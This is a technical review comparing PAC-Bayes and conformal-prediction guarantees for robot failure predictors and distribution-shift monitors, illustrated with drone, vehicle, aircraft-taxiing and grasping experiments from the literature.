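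They tested this on a simulated vehicle that steers between cylinders. The new cylinders' radii were 11 cm larger on average, which gave B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the policy's collision rate under the shift was guaranteed to be at most 19.7%, and the actual rate was 8.2%. Training directly on the wider cylinders gave a bound of 11.0%.

The same inequality applies to a failure predictor, because its error on a run is also either 0 or 1. For the drone with random obstacles, a shift with B = 0.0819 would raise the bound on the predictor's error from 12.8% to about 28%. The drone crashed in 25.3% of the original runs. A predictor that never warned would have been wrong on just those runs, so its error would have been lower than the bound after the shift.

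Engineers also have to know B, which they can calculate for a simulator's settings but not for an unfamiliar building. If the new conditions include anything that was impossible in training, such as a cylinder wider than the training maximum, the divergence is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, avoid this last problem by measuring a shift with the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the average distance the old environments must move to become the new ones. If that distance is at most ρ, the penalty for the shift is ρ times the controller's sensitivity, meaning the most its loss can change per unit of change in the environment. They criticise the earlier penalty for being the same for every policy, whereas theirs is smaller for controllers that react less to disturbances.

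Their method doesn't directly apply to failure prediction because it needs a loss that changes gradually. Moving an obstacle by a millimetre can turn a near miss into a crash and change the predictor's error from 0 to 1. Nobody appears to have published a PAC-Bayes bound designed for failure predictors under shift.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that predicts how well a robot will meet a formal requirement, such as an aircraft staying above 60 feet. The monitor subtracts a conformal margin for error from each prediction. If the margin is large enough in 80% of new runs, then at any one check, at most 20% of all runs can look safe and still fail.

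To keep that 80% guarantee under a shift with a total variation distance of 0.1, the engineers choose a margin that covers about 90% of the calibration runs. With a distance of 0.2 or more, no finite margin works. In a test from *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), only the version with the larger margin reached the intended 80% under shift. The method also needs the robot's state, such as its height, not just camera images.

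The distribution shift that affects a guarantee can be smaller than the change in the environment. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) learns a warning region from states where people judged that the policy had gone wrong. Its guarantee depends only on how the distribution of those error states changes, so starting a drone farther from the obstacles may hardly affect it. However, a total variation distance of 0.1 between the old and new error-state distributions can raise the permitted miss rate by up to 19 percentage points.

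Some recent monitors for vision-language-action policies address distribution shift without extending the guarantee to cover it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) evaluates its monitor under shift only by experiment. *VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts the kind of shift from the first image and the instruction. It feeds this prediction into a simple failure predictor, along with features of the robot's movements and the policy's internal activity.

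## How does a conformal guarantee compare with a PAC-Bayes one?

Conformal methods can also limit missed failures if engineers set the threshold using dangerous situations instead of normal ones. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this with a few dozen dangerous examples, whereas Farid and colleagues use thousands of simulated runs. Farid and colleagues criticize an early version of this work, arguing that a conformal guarantee may not hold for the particular predictor an engineer builds.

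### A threshold from thirty dangerous situations

The main example is a system that warns a driver who is about to get too close to another car. A program predicts where nearby cars will be, and the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one. Whether a situation counts as dangerous depends on the true distance, but the system has only the prediction when it has to warn or stay silent.

Suppose engineers have recordings of 30 dangerous situations, and the largest distance the program predicted in any of them was 12 metres. The alarm sounds whenever the predicted distance is 12 metres or less, so it misses a new dangerous situation only if the predicted distance is larger than in all 30 recordings. If the new situation is exchangeable with the old ones, the probability of a miss is at most 1/31, or about 3.2%.

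This is the same rule as for whole-run thresholds, applied to dangerous situations instead of successful runs. A 5% limit on missed alarms therefore requires at least 19 dangerous examples, and a limit of ε requires about 1/ε.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If the program had once predicted 80 metres just before a near collision, the system would sound whenever it predicted 80 metres or less, which is almost always the case in traffic. Too little data also causes false alarms. With nine dangerous examples, even the most sensitive threshold, set at the largest predicted distance, allows a 10% miss rate. To halve that rate, the system would have to sound half the time regardless of the score, so at least half of all safe situations would trigger an alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues prove this for systems that use only the rank of the score.

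The method was tested on two datasets of real driving, using one vehicle's path from each scene because paths from the same scene resemble one another. The threshold was set using about 50 to 70 dangerous examples. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and in one of the datasets, nuScenes, well under 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm.

In a second test, a neural network estimated the probability that a robot gripper would pick up a synthetic object. With a 5% limit on the miss rate, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When Luo, Zhao and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with random numbers, the miss rate still met the limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of successful grasps.

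All these miss rates are averages over many splits. For the second collection of driving recordings, the standard deviation between splits was about 3 to 5 percentage points. At a 2% limit, it was 3.1 points, more than the limit itself. The paper describes the variation as very low, but it reports variances, which are in squared units and so look small (about 0.001 to 0.0024). Part of the spread probably comes from testing each threshold on only a few dozen dangerous situations, but the thresholds also differ.

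### Learning danger from a person who says stop

The driver warning system needs a formula for danger, such as a minimum distance. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, replaces the formula with a person's judgement:

1. Show a person simulated runs and let them stop any run that looks unsafe.
2. Save the robot's state at each stop.
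3. Measure the distance from each saved state to its nearest neighbour among the others.
4. Sort these distances and choose one as the alarm radius. With 25 saved states and a 20% limit on missed alarms, it is the 21st smallest.
5. Raise an alarm when the robot comes within this radius of any saved state.

The method uses the same states to define the dangerous region and to set its size. This works because it treats each saved state in turn as the new one, so it handles saved and new states alike. Strictly, the new state should also count as a possible neighbour of the saved ones. Leaving it out can only increase their distances and therefore the radius, so the bound still holds.

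The bound covers whole runs because each unsafe run contributes exactly one saved state. An alarm at the moment the person would have stopped the run counts as a success, so the guarantee provides advance warning only if the person stops runs early.

In one simulation, a drone's controller did not know about the pillars in a room, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. With 25 saved states and a 20% limit on its miss rate, the system prevented every collision in 50 test flights, although the limit would have allowed about five. In the second simulation, one of the researchers watched 200 flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The system compared compressed camera images, and its average miss rate stayed within the limit for all four compression methods.

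Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one. The method then did better than most standard classifiers and about as well as the best, a random forest. They had to hold back 10 of the 25 unsafe runs to calibrate the random forest's threshold, and with only ten examples, they could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/11, or 9%.

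### What an average can hide

Both warning systems have *marginal* guarantees, which bound the error rate averaged over random draws of both the calibration data and the new data. A *training-conditional* guarantee bounds, with a stated confidence, the error rate of the particular detector built from the data at hand.

Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe how much the two guarantees can differ. Suppose 5% of calibration sets produce a warning system that misses every danger, and the rest produce one that misses none. The average miss rate is 5%, so the marginal guarantee holds, but an engineer with one of the bad sets has a useless system and no way of knowing it.

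This is the basis of Farid and colleagues' criticism. A PAC-Bayes bound is training-conditional because it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments. They tested conformal predictors on their toy problem, in which a run fails if the sum of one visible and one hidden number is too large. On average, the predictors stayed below the guaranteed limit of 5%. But results varied enough between training sets that one standard deviation above the average was more than 5%, which means many individual predictors exceeded the limit.

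They add that engineers can make bad PAC-Bayes predictors as rare as they like by choosing a smaller δ. They call doing the same in conformal prediction "non-trivial" and say that a modification that provides high-probability guarantees is computationally intractable except in very simple settings.

The conformal guarantee covers only the average miss rate over possible calibration sets, and this limitation matters most to a manufacturer. Suppose a company calibrates one warning system on 30 dangerous situations and installs it in 10,000 cars. The average miss rate is 3.2%, but there is a 21% chance that the company's system misses more than 5% of dangers, and every car would then have that higher miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues likewise say that their guarantee may reassure individual drivers more than the owner of a large fleet.

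### How far off one detector can be

For split conformal methods, which build the score and set the threshold from separate data, the spread between detectors follows a known formula. The false-alarm monitor with 99 calibration images and a 5% limit raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score. Its true false-alarm rate is above 5% exactly when fewer than five of the 99 calibration scores are among the highest 5% of all normal scores.

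If the calibration images are independent, each has a 5% chance of being in that group. There is about a 44% chance that fewer than five of them are, so about 44% of such monitors have a true false-alarm rate above 5%. Across monitors, this rate follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 5 and 95. Its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.022. About 2.5% of monitors have a true rate above 10%.

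A higher threshold fixes this. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the 98th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, its true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only when at most one of those 99 falls in the top 5% of the score distribution. The probability of this is 3.9%, so the engineers can be about 96% confident that their own monitor meets the limit. However, the average false-alarm rate falls to 2%, and the monitor will also miss more shifts.

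Vovk (2012) proves the general result behind this calculation in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. He also gives a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that adds √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)] to the average rate. For the stricter monitor, this formula guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 15% at the same confidence, so the exact count is well worth the small extra effort.

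### Which version is intractable?

Vovk's result appeared ten years before Farid and colleagues' paper, and it requires no more computing than sorting a list. To support their claim of intractability, Farid and colleagues cite Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, which concerns guarantees for each individual input. For a driver warning system, such a guarantee would mean a miss rate of at most 5% in rain, at night and in every other circumstance.

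Such guarantees are impossible to achieve in any useful way without assumptions about the data. Prediction intervals, for example, would have to be infinitely long on average for almost every input. Barber, Candès and colleagues also prove that a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population is essentially no easier to achieve than a 99.5% guarantee overall.

But the paper states in a footnote that Vovk's conditioning on the training data is "very different" from this. PAC-Bayes bounds don't hold for individual inputs either, since they average over environments. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) makes the same point about training-conditional conformal guarantees, which still average over new inputs. Engineers who care about a particular circumstance, such as rain, can calibrate a separate threshold on rainy examples, but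 a 5% limit then requires at least 19 dangerous situations in the rain.

The criticism fits *full* conformal prediction somewhat better. These methods use all the data both to fit the model and to set the threshold, which generally means refitting the model for every possible value of the new reading. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) describes this computation as often intractable and explains that researchers introduced split methods for this reason.

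Bian and Barber prove that full conformal prediction has no general training-conditional guarantee at its intended level, however much computing power is available. They construct a learning algorithm for which, with a 5% error limit and enough data, nearly 5% of training sets produce a predictor that is almost always wrong. According to *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023), the guarantee does hold if the algorithm is stable, which roughly means that changing a few training examples barely alters the fitted model.

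Luo, Zhao and colleagues' method is a split one because their prediction program learned from other data, so Vovk's result applies to it. The human-feedback system is a full conformal method, though it avoids the refitting, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the Beta distribution does not directly apply to it. When they repeated the calibration 1,000 times on artificial data, the true miss rates generally stayed close to the limit. This is plausible because adding one saved state changes only the distances for which it is the nearest neighbour.

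Even full conformal prediction can provide high confidence in a crude way. If the miss rate averages 0.25% over training sets, then at most one set in twenty can produce a miss rate above 5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. Running the method with a 0.25% limit therefore gives a 5% limit with 95% confidence. The computation is no harder, but the method needs at least 399 unsafe examples.

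Training-conditional guarantees have since become an "increasingly popular" research topic, according to *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026).

### Two rates that measure different things

Researchers on both sides agree that conformal prediction needs less data. Farid and colleagues write that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, compared with 1/√N for PAC-Bayes bounds. Luo, Zhao and colleagues say that meeting a limit of ε takes about 1/ε dangerous examples with conformal prediction and about 1/ε² with standard learning theory.

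Comparing a 1/n rate for conformal methods with a 1/√n rate for PAC-Bayes is misleading because both rates apply to the same conformal detector. If no scores are tied, the *average* false-alarm rate over all calibration sets is below the chosen limit by less than 1/(n + 1), which is one percentage point for 99 examples and a hundredth of a point for 9,999. A *single* detector's rate varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2.2 points for 99 examples and 0.22 points for 9,999, shrinking roughly as 1/√n. A PAC-Bayes penalty applies to one training set, so it should be compared with this standard deviation.

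The 1/ε² rule also overstates how much data high confidence requires. Luo, Zhao and colleagues derive it from Hoeffding's inequality and call that bound the tightest possible apart from constant factors. By their formula, a 5% miss limit with 95% confidence takes about 600 dangerous examples, even if the system catches all of them. The exact calculation gives 59. If the threshold is the highest score among 59 independent dangerous situations, the true miss rate exceeds 5% only if none of them is among the highest-scoring 5% of all dangerous situations. The probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 0.05.

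High confidence therefore takes about three times the marginal minimum of 19 examples, not thirty times. The nuScenes tests had 50 to 70 dangerous examples, which would have been enough to support a 5% limit on the miss rate with 92 to 97% confidence. That guarantee would have required a somewhat more sensitive threshold, which would have caused more false alarms.

The 1/√N pattern matters when engineers want to run close to the miss-rate limit to avoid extra false alarms. With 2,500 dangerous examples, a threshold that misses about 4% of them keeps the true miss rate below 5% with 99% confidence. Four times as much data would halve the gap between those two rates.

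### Compared with a plain test on fresh runs

Vovk notes that his guarantee is very similar to the oldest method, which counts a finished detector's errors on held-out data and calculates a bound from the count. He adds that several researchers have found this held-out estimate "surprisingly difficult to beat". The estimate is also hard for PAC-Bayes bounds to match.

Suppose engineers have a finished failure-prediction network and 10,000 fresh, independent runs, of which 2,500 fail. They can limit both kinds of error as follows:

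1. For each failed run, note the network's highest danger score before the failure.
2. Choose a threshold that is higher than about 4% of these scores, so the true rate of missed failures is below 5% with 99% confidence.
3. Count the false alarms at that threshold in the 7,500 successful runs.

The successful runs were not used to choose the threshold, so they are a fair test of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true false-alarm rate is at most 1.8 percentage points above the measured one, again with 99% confidence.

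With the same data, the penalty in Farid and colleagues' class-conditional bound is about 16 percentage points, so the bound could not certify a 5% limit even for a predictor that caught every failure in training. If only 100 of the 10,000 runs were failures, their bound would be useless, but the engineers could still set their threshold at the lowest of the 100 danger scores and have 99% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. That threshold might cause many false alarms.

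PAC-Bayes training on those runs is worthwhile only if it improves the predictor by more than the extra penalty. For Farid and colleagues' drone, it seems to have changed the predictor very little.

No experiment in these papers compares the two methods directly. Farid and colleagues test only the conformal method on their toy problem, Luo, Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches only in theory, and Feldman and colleagues compare their method with ordinary classifiers. A fair test would use the same network, runs and confidence level for both methods, then compare how many false alarms each raises when certified to the same miss rate.

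### Assumptions, before and after a shift

Farid and colleagues say that conformal prediction needs a milder assumption, exchangeability instead of independence. That is true of the marginal guarantee, but engineers who want confidence in one particular detector need the Beta calculation, which requires independent calibration examples. If all the examples come from the same foggy week, they may be unrepresentative in the same way, and the true rate can then vary far more than the calculated distribution would indicate.

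Luo, Zhao and colleagues also claim an advantage for conformal prediction when new situations depend on one another, such as several moments in the same drive. Their definition of the PAC guarantee requires independent new data. But if the training examples are independent, a PAC bound on the error rate also holds for each new moment on its own, even if the new moments depend on one another. With such dependence, neither approach guarantees that errors will be spread evenly over many drives.

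If a distribution shift makes failures more common, a predictor's total error can rise even when its error rates on failed and successful runs stay the same. Suppose a predictor misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms in 7% of successful runs. If a quarter of runs fail, its total error is 10.25%. If conditions get worse and half of them fail, the total rises to 13.5%. After such a change, the 12.8% bound on total error for the drone with random obstacles would no longer hold, but a separate bound on missed failures would, provided that the failures themselves still look the same.

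Luo, Zhao and colleagues confirmed this for their system by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, which made no qualitative difference to its performance. They also point out that a new calibration set is fairly easy to build after a shift, because it needs only about 50 dangerous examples.

Changes in the *kind* of failure are more serious. Feldman and colleagues varied how often the drone started in the upper half of the room, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. When a quarter of the flights that produced the calibration data had started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near the 5% limit for every mix of starting positions. When none of those flights had started there, the miss rate rose significantly as upper-half starts became common.

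Acting on the warnings can also cause a shift. When the drone's controller treated the dangerous region as an obstacle and always steered around it, collisions fell only from 52% to 32%. With a 10% miss limit, we might expect about 5%, but the drone now hit the corners of the pillars, where it had rarely crashed before. Collisions fell to 14% when the controller behaved normally until the planned path entered the dangerous region, and only then steered towards a path that had been safe before.

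The table compares the methods for a 5% limit.

| Method | Error it bounds | What the bound averages over | Data needed for 5% | Assumption | What survives a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal warning system, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues | Missed alarms in dangerous situations | New situations and the draw of calibration data | At least 19 dangerous examples | New dangerous situations exchangeable with the old | The bound, if only the frequency of danger changes |
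| Human-feedback system, by Feldman and colleagues | Missed alarms in runs that a person would stop | New runs and the draw of saved states | At least 19 saved states | Independent saved states | The bound, if the states where runs go wrong keep the same distribution |
| Split conformal with a stricter threshold, by Vovk | False alarms or missed failures, depending on the calibration data | New data only, with stated confidence | At least 59 examples for 95% confidence | Independent examples | The bound, if only the mix of successes and failures changes |
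| PAC-Bayes predictor, by Farid and colleagues | Total error, or false alarms and missed failures separately | New environments and networks drawn from the posterior, with stated confidence | Not reached: the lowest bound on total error was 8.7%, with 10,000 environments | Independent environments | The separate bounds, if only the mix changes; the bound on total error may fail |
| Held-out test of a finished predictor | False alarms and missed failures separately | New runs only, with stated confidence | At least 59 failed runs without a miss, for 95% confidence | Independent runs | The bounds, if only the mix changes |

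## Does an alarm mean that the robot is about to fail?

An alarm from a shift detector is evidence that the robot's readings have changed. Such a change doesn't always lead to failure, and a robot can also fail when its readings haven't changed. The table shows the four combinations for a drone trained to fly between cylinders.

| Case | Example | What a shift detector should do | What a failure predictor should do |
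|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | Wind blows the drone towards the cylinders | Raise an alarm | Raise an alarm on flights that will end in a crash |
| Harmless shift | The new fields have fewer cylinders | Raise an alarm | Stay silent |
| Failure without a shift | The drone clips a cylinder in a field of the usual kind | Stay silent | Raise an alarm |
| Neither | The drone crosses a field of the usual kind safely | Stay silent | Stay silent |

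A shift is harmful if it makes failures more frequent or more severe on average. Even a correct alarm about a harmful shift therefore does little to predict whether the current run will fail. For example, if the shift raises the failure rate from 5% to 25%, three out of four runs still succeed.

### Shifts that no test can promise to catch

The total variation distance between the old and new data limits how often any monitor can detect a shift. An alarm is an event, so the shift can change its probability by at most this distance. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the distance between the old and new distributions of images is 0.02, the probability of an alarm on a new image is at most 3%. A better score or a larger calibration set can't raise this limit.

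More readings make a shift easier to detect. Suppose the share of runway images with glare rises from 10% to 12%, and the monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate. For ten independent images, the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the change is at most 0.2, so the probability of an alarm is at most 21%. Even an ideal test designed for these two percentages would need about 3,100 images to detect this change 90% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. At one image per trip and 50 trips a day, collecting them would take about two months. However many readings the monitor collects, some shifts will be too small to detect reliably, so no distribution-free test can guarantee detection of every shift.

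The same inequality also limits how much a shift can raise the failure rate, because a failure is an event. If the distribution of a robot's environments moves by 0.02, the failure rate of a fixed policy rises by at most two percentage points. That may still be serious for a reliable robot, because a rise from 0.1% to 2.1% means 21 times as many failures.

This reassurance applies to the whole environment, including whatever the sensors miss. In one hardware test by Farid and colleagues, a fan blew on the drone at up to about 5 metres per second while the obstacles followed the same distribution as in training. The drone chose its path from a depth image, which doesn't show wind. A monitor that reads only those images would raise an alarm no more often with the fan on than off. A score that doesn't respond to a visible change, as an autoencoder's may not respond to fog, has the same weakness.

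### Raising an alarm when costs exceed a bound

In 2021, Farid and colleagues introduced a test that can detect wind because it uses the cost of each finished run, a number between 0 and 1. They call a shift harmful if the policy's expected cost is higher in the new environments than in the training ones.

The method first trains the policy with a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives 99% confidence that the policy's expected cost under the training conditions is at most some value C. The bound holds for a single policy drawn from the posterior, so the robot needs to run only that policy in the new environments for a fair comparison with C.

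The robot then completes n runs in new environments. If their average cost is c, the monitor raises an alarm when

c − C > √[ln(1/a)/(2n)].

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average exceeds its expected value by that much with probability at most a. Adding the 1% chance that C is too low gives a false-alarm rate of at most a + 1%.

Farid and colleagues present this as two tests. The first calculates an upper limit on the p-value, exp(−2n(c − C)²), and compares it with a significance level. The second calculates a lower confidence bound on the rise in expected cost and raises an alarm if that bound is above zero. Farid and colleagues conclude that the p-value test performs slightly better, but only the confidence-bound test has guaranteed error rates.

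Both tests reduce to the rule above. For the drone, the p-value test uses a = 5%, while the other uses a = 4% and leaves 1% for an error in C. This difference in a is enough to explain a slight difference in performance. The p-value test has a guarantee too, of at most 6% false alarms.

A symmetric rule gives an all-clear when the average cost is far enough *below* a lower bound on the training cost. If neither rule applies, the monitor outputs "unknown". Farid and colleagues limit the probability of a false all-clear, which they call the false-negative rate. But a monitor that always output "unknown" would meet the limits on both false alarms and false all-clears, so these limits do not bound how often harmful shifts raise no alarm.

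### Mugs, bowls and wind

The first experiment used a robot arm that had learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs. A grasp has a cost of 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, and the bound was C = 0.1. With 500 mugs, the paper's main theorem would add at least 0.14 to the training cost, so the 0.1 presumably comes from a tighter version of the bound.

The monitor raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. Four grasps can be enough because, if three of them fail, the failure rate is 0.75 and the p-value is at most exp(−2 × 4 × 0.65²), or about 0.034.

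Farid and colleagues also scattered mugs over increasingly large areas. With ten grasps per area, the real arm's monitor raised an alarm only when the mugs' positions ranged over half a metre. At a 5% significance level, the monitor raises an alarm only if at least five of the ten grasps fail. An exact binomial test would require only four failures, because a policy that fails 10% of the time has a 1.3% chance of failing four or more times in ten.

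An all-clear takes much longer. For this arm, with a = 4%, it would require at least 161 successful grasps in a row.

The drone's cost depends on how close it comes to an obstacle, so near misses count as well as crashes. Farid and colleagues tested the detectors on simulated batches of ten flights. One setting had four randomly placed obstacles and almost the same expected cost as the training fields. There, two detectors that use the policy network's confidence in its output raised alarms on 100% and 98.6% of batches, while the cost-based tests did so on 0.1%.

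The confidence-based detectors correctly flagged that the fields had changed, but they could not distinguish this harmless change from a harmful one. Their false-alarm rate also exceeded 5% on new batches from the training distribution, so their thresholds were too sensitive even for detecting shifts.

On the real drone, the cost-based monitor raised an alarm only at the fan's highest setting. It raised none in ten flights through fields with narrower gaps, where the limit on the p-value was 0.19. These fields were meant to be harder, so this may have been a missed detection.

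The method's main drawback is that the robot must finish runs to measure their costs, and it may crash in doing so. The guarantee also covers only one test, on a batch whose size the engineers fixed in advance. The grasping results show the evidence after every bowl, but an engineer who tested after every grasp and stopped at the first alarm would have a higher false-alarm rate than the guarantee allows. Farid and colleagues leave continuous monitoring to future work.

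### Checking after every outcome

Podkopaev and Ramdas do allow a check after every outcome:

1. Measure the model's average error on held-out labelled data, and calculate an upper confidence bound U on its true error.
2. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound L on the expected error, averaged over all the new readings so far.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U by more than a chosen tolerance.

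The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If U and the whole series each have a 2.5% chance of error, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The tolerance and the uncertainty both delay an alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out examples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of 5 points, L must be about 7.5 points above the measured error before the monitor raises an alarm.

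The test requires new readings to be independent but allows their distribution to drift. When it drifts, the test evaluates the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can mask a recent increase. Suppose a fleet fails in 5% of its first 1,000 runs and 25% of later runs. If the test tolerates a 5-point increase over the initial rate, the average stays within that tolerance for another 333 runs.

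As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every reading and accepting a guarantee on the average run length instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method for detecting harmful changes, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in error.

Experiments with altered images show that it is hard to judge harm by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line or moved within the frame. Moving the digit looks to a person like the mildest of the three changes, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error by more than the 10-point tolerance. In a test with three levels of fog on small photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently did harm. If an input monitor raised an alarm at all three levels, two of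 the alarms would be for shifts that did not consistently do harm.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) later proposed a betting-based test for a model's risk in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. The Python library MAPIE implements Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. According to its documentation, this method needs at least some labels, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) offers an option when labels are scarce.

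*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces the labels with a second model that estimates the first one's error from the input. Engineers use labelled data to choose a cut-off for the estimate, and the monitor tracks how many new inputs have estimates above it. The estimate can be fairly crude. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the error. At the chosen cut-offs, less than 20% of the flagged calibration examples had low errors. After a shift, this share was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

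The limit on false alarms then depends on the extra assumption that inputs with low error but a high estimate do not become more common after the shift. Nobody can check this without labels. For example, if the second model has learned to predict large errors for dark images, a run of dark but easy images could set off a false alarm.

### An alarm with a fallback

Engineers can also tie an alarm to safety without seeing outcomes during operation. To do this, they need a measure of danger that they can check beforehand and a safe action for the robot to take when the alarm sounds.

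*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) demonstrates this with a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. The aircraft estimates its position with a neural network trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In one set of 20 runs, it started raining after 20 seconds. The position estimates immediately became unreliable, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

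Their controller uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their method adds a fallback plan and a calibrated alarm:

1. Choose the largest acceptable perception error. For the aircraft, this was 1.3 metres from the centre line and 7 degrees in heading.
2. At every step, choose a movement that keeps the plane on the runway for any error within those limits, and that leaves a safe fallback available. Here the fallback is to brake to a stop using only the wheel sensors.
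3. Collect calibration runs in which the plane's true position is known. From each run where the error exceeds the limit, save the nonconformity score at the first moment it does so.
4. Set an alarm threshold low enough to catch most of these scores.
5. When the alarm sounds, carry out the fallback plan from the previous step.

The second step matters because a fallback isn't always safe. For example, a delivery drone that loses its vision above a busy road can't simply land. In a simplified simulation, the controller slowed the drone before it crossed a road until it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a landing plan only after the failure, landed the drone on the road.

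If δ is the chosen miss limit and m is the number of saved scores, the probability that no alarm has sounded by the time the error first exceeds its limit is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + d,

where d is the total variation distance between the situations at that moment in calibration and in use. Each run contributes only one score, so correlation between frames does no harm. The same expression limits the probability that the plane leaves the runway.

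In a test by Sinha and colleagues, an alarm usually did mean that the robot was about to fail. They used 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs, each of which started in clear weather that could then deteriorate. With a total limit of 10%, no plane left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The other stops were unnecessary. Even at a limit of 5%, the monitor hardly ever stopped a plane that had no perception fault.

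The network had not been trained on the weather in these tests, but the monitor had been calibrated on runs from the same mix of conditions. The guarantee therefore covers a shift that engineers anticipated and sampled. In other weather, d may be large, and Sinha and colleagues say nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. If d were 0.3, the 10% limit would rise to 40%.

The guarantee also assumes that the wheel sensors always work, that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits and that a stopped plane is safe. With nine or fewer calibration runs that contain perception faults, the alarm would always have to sound to meet a 10% limit. Once the fallback starts, the plane can't return to normal operation.

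### Planning for the worst pedestrian

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, a controller for keeping a simulated car from hitting a pedestrian. Ten small neural networks predict where the pedestrian will walk, and the score is how much their predictions disagree. While the score is low, the car avoids the average predicted path. When the score passes a conformal threshold, the car avoids the pedestrian's *reachable set*, which is every place the pedestrian could reach at a maximum speed of 4.5 metres per second.

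In half of the 20 simulations, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. SODA-MPC avoided collisions in all 20. When the pedestrian behaved normally, SODA-MPC got the car past them in 60% of the runs, compared with 70% for a controller that always relied on the predictions. A controller that always used the reachable set was also safe but consistently failed to reach its goal.

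The threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of about 4% per reading, and the measured rate was 4.4%. The monitor flagged 91.3% of the readings taken after the pedestrian changed behaviour. All the misses came in the first two checks after the change, a delay of about 0.4 seconds. In that time the pedestrian could run almost 2 metres, and the car, at its initial speed of 10 metres per second, would travel about 4 metres.

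Like other conformal thresholds set on normal data, this one limits false alarms but not missed ones. Until an alarm sounds, the car relies on predictions that may be badly wrong. After it sounds, safety depends on the assumed maximum speed, which a cyclist could easily exceed.

The calibration may also be flawed. Contreras and colleagues set aside one reading from each of 100 training trajectories for calibration and trained the networks on the remaining readings. Each reading covers 14 consecutive positions, so a calibration reading overlaps heavily with its neighbours in the training set and may resemble the training data more than a new reading would. The 4.4% false-alarm rate suggests that this did little harm here, but that rate comes from only ten trajectories.

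They also tested the monitor on recorded traffic with a larger prediction program, Trajectron++, this time taking the calibration readings from separate scenes. It detected 91.7% of the trajectories with altered pedestrian behaviour. But it raised at least one alarm in 13.9% of normal trajectories, because the 4% limit applied to single readings.

### Inputs or outcomes?

The best argument for monitoring inputs is that some failures are too serious to wait for. Suppose a change raises a drone's crash rate from one flight in 1,000 to one in 100. A test that counts crashes needs about 670 flights to have a 90% chance of detecting the change with a 1% false-alarm rate. The drone would crash six or seven times in those flights, on average.

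An input monitor can warn before the first failure. On the evening runway, recency prediction gave 68 minutes' warning while the planes were still taxiing safely. In their 2022 overview, Sinha and colleagues ask whether a robot can use all its sensors to detect, before a failure occurs, that a learned system will perform poorly.

Even a shift that turns out to be harmless matters to engineers who rely on earlier tests. A failure rate measured under the old conditions is not evidence about the new ones, so someone has to check whether the robot is still safe.

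The best argument for monitoring outcomes is that working conditions are always changing a little. With enough data, a sensitive input test will detect even a tiny shift, so eventually its alarms are almost useless for judging safety. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model much more expensive to use. Outcome monitors don't raise alarms for these tiny shifts, and they can detect problems that no image shows, such as wind. They don't always need a crash to raise an alarm, because near misses can count as bad outcomes.

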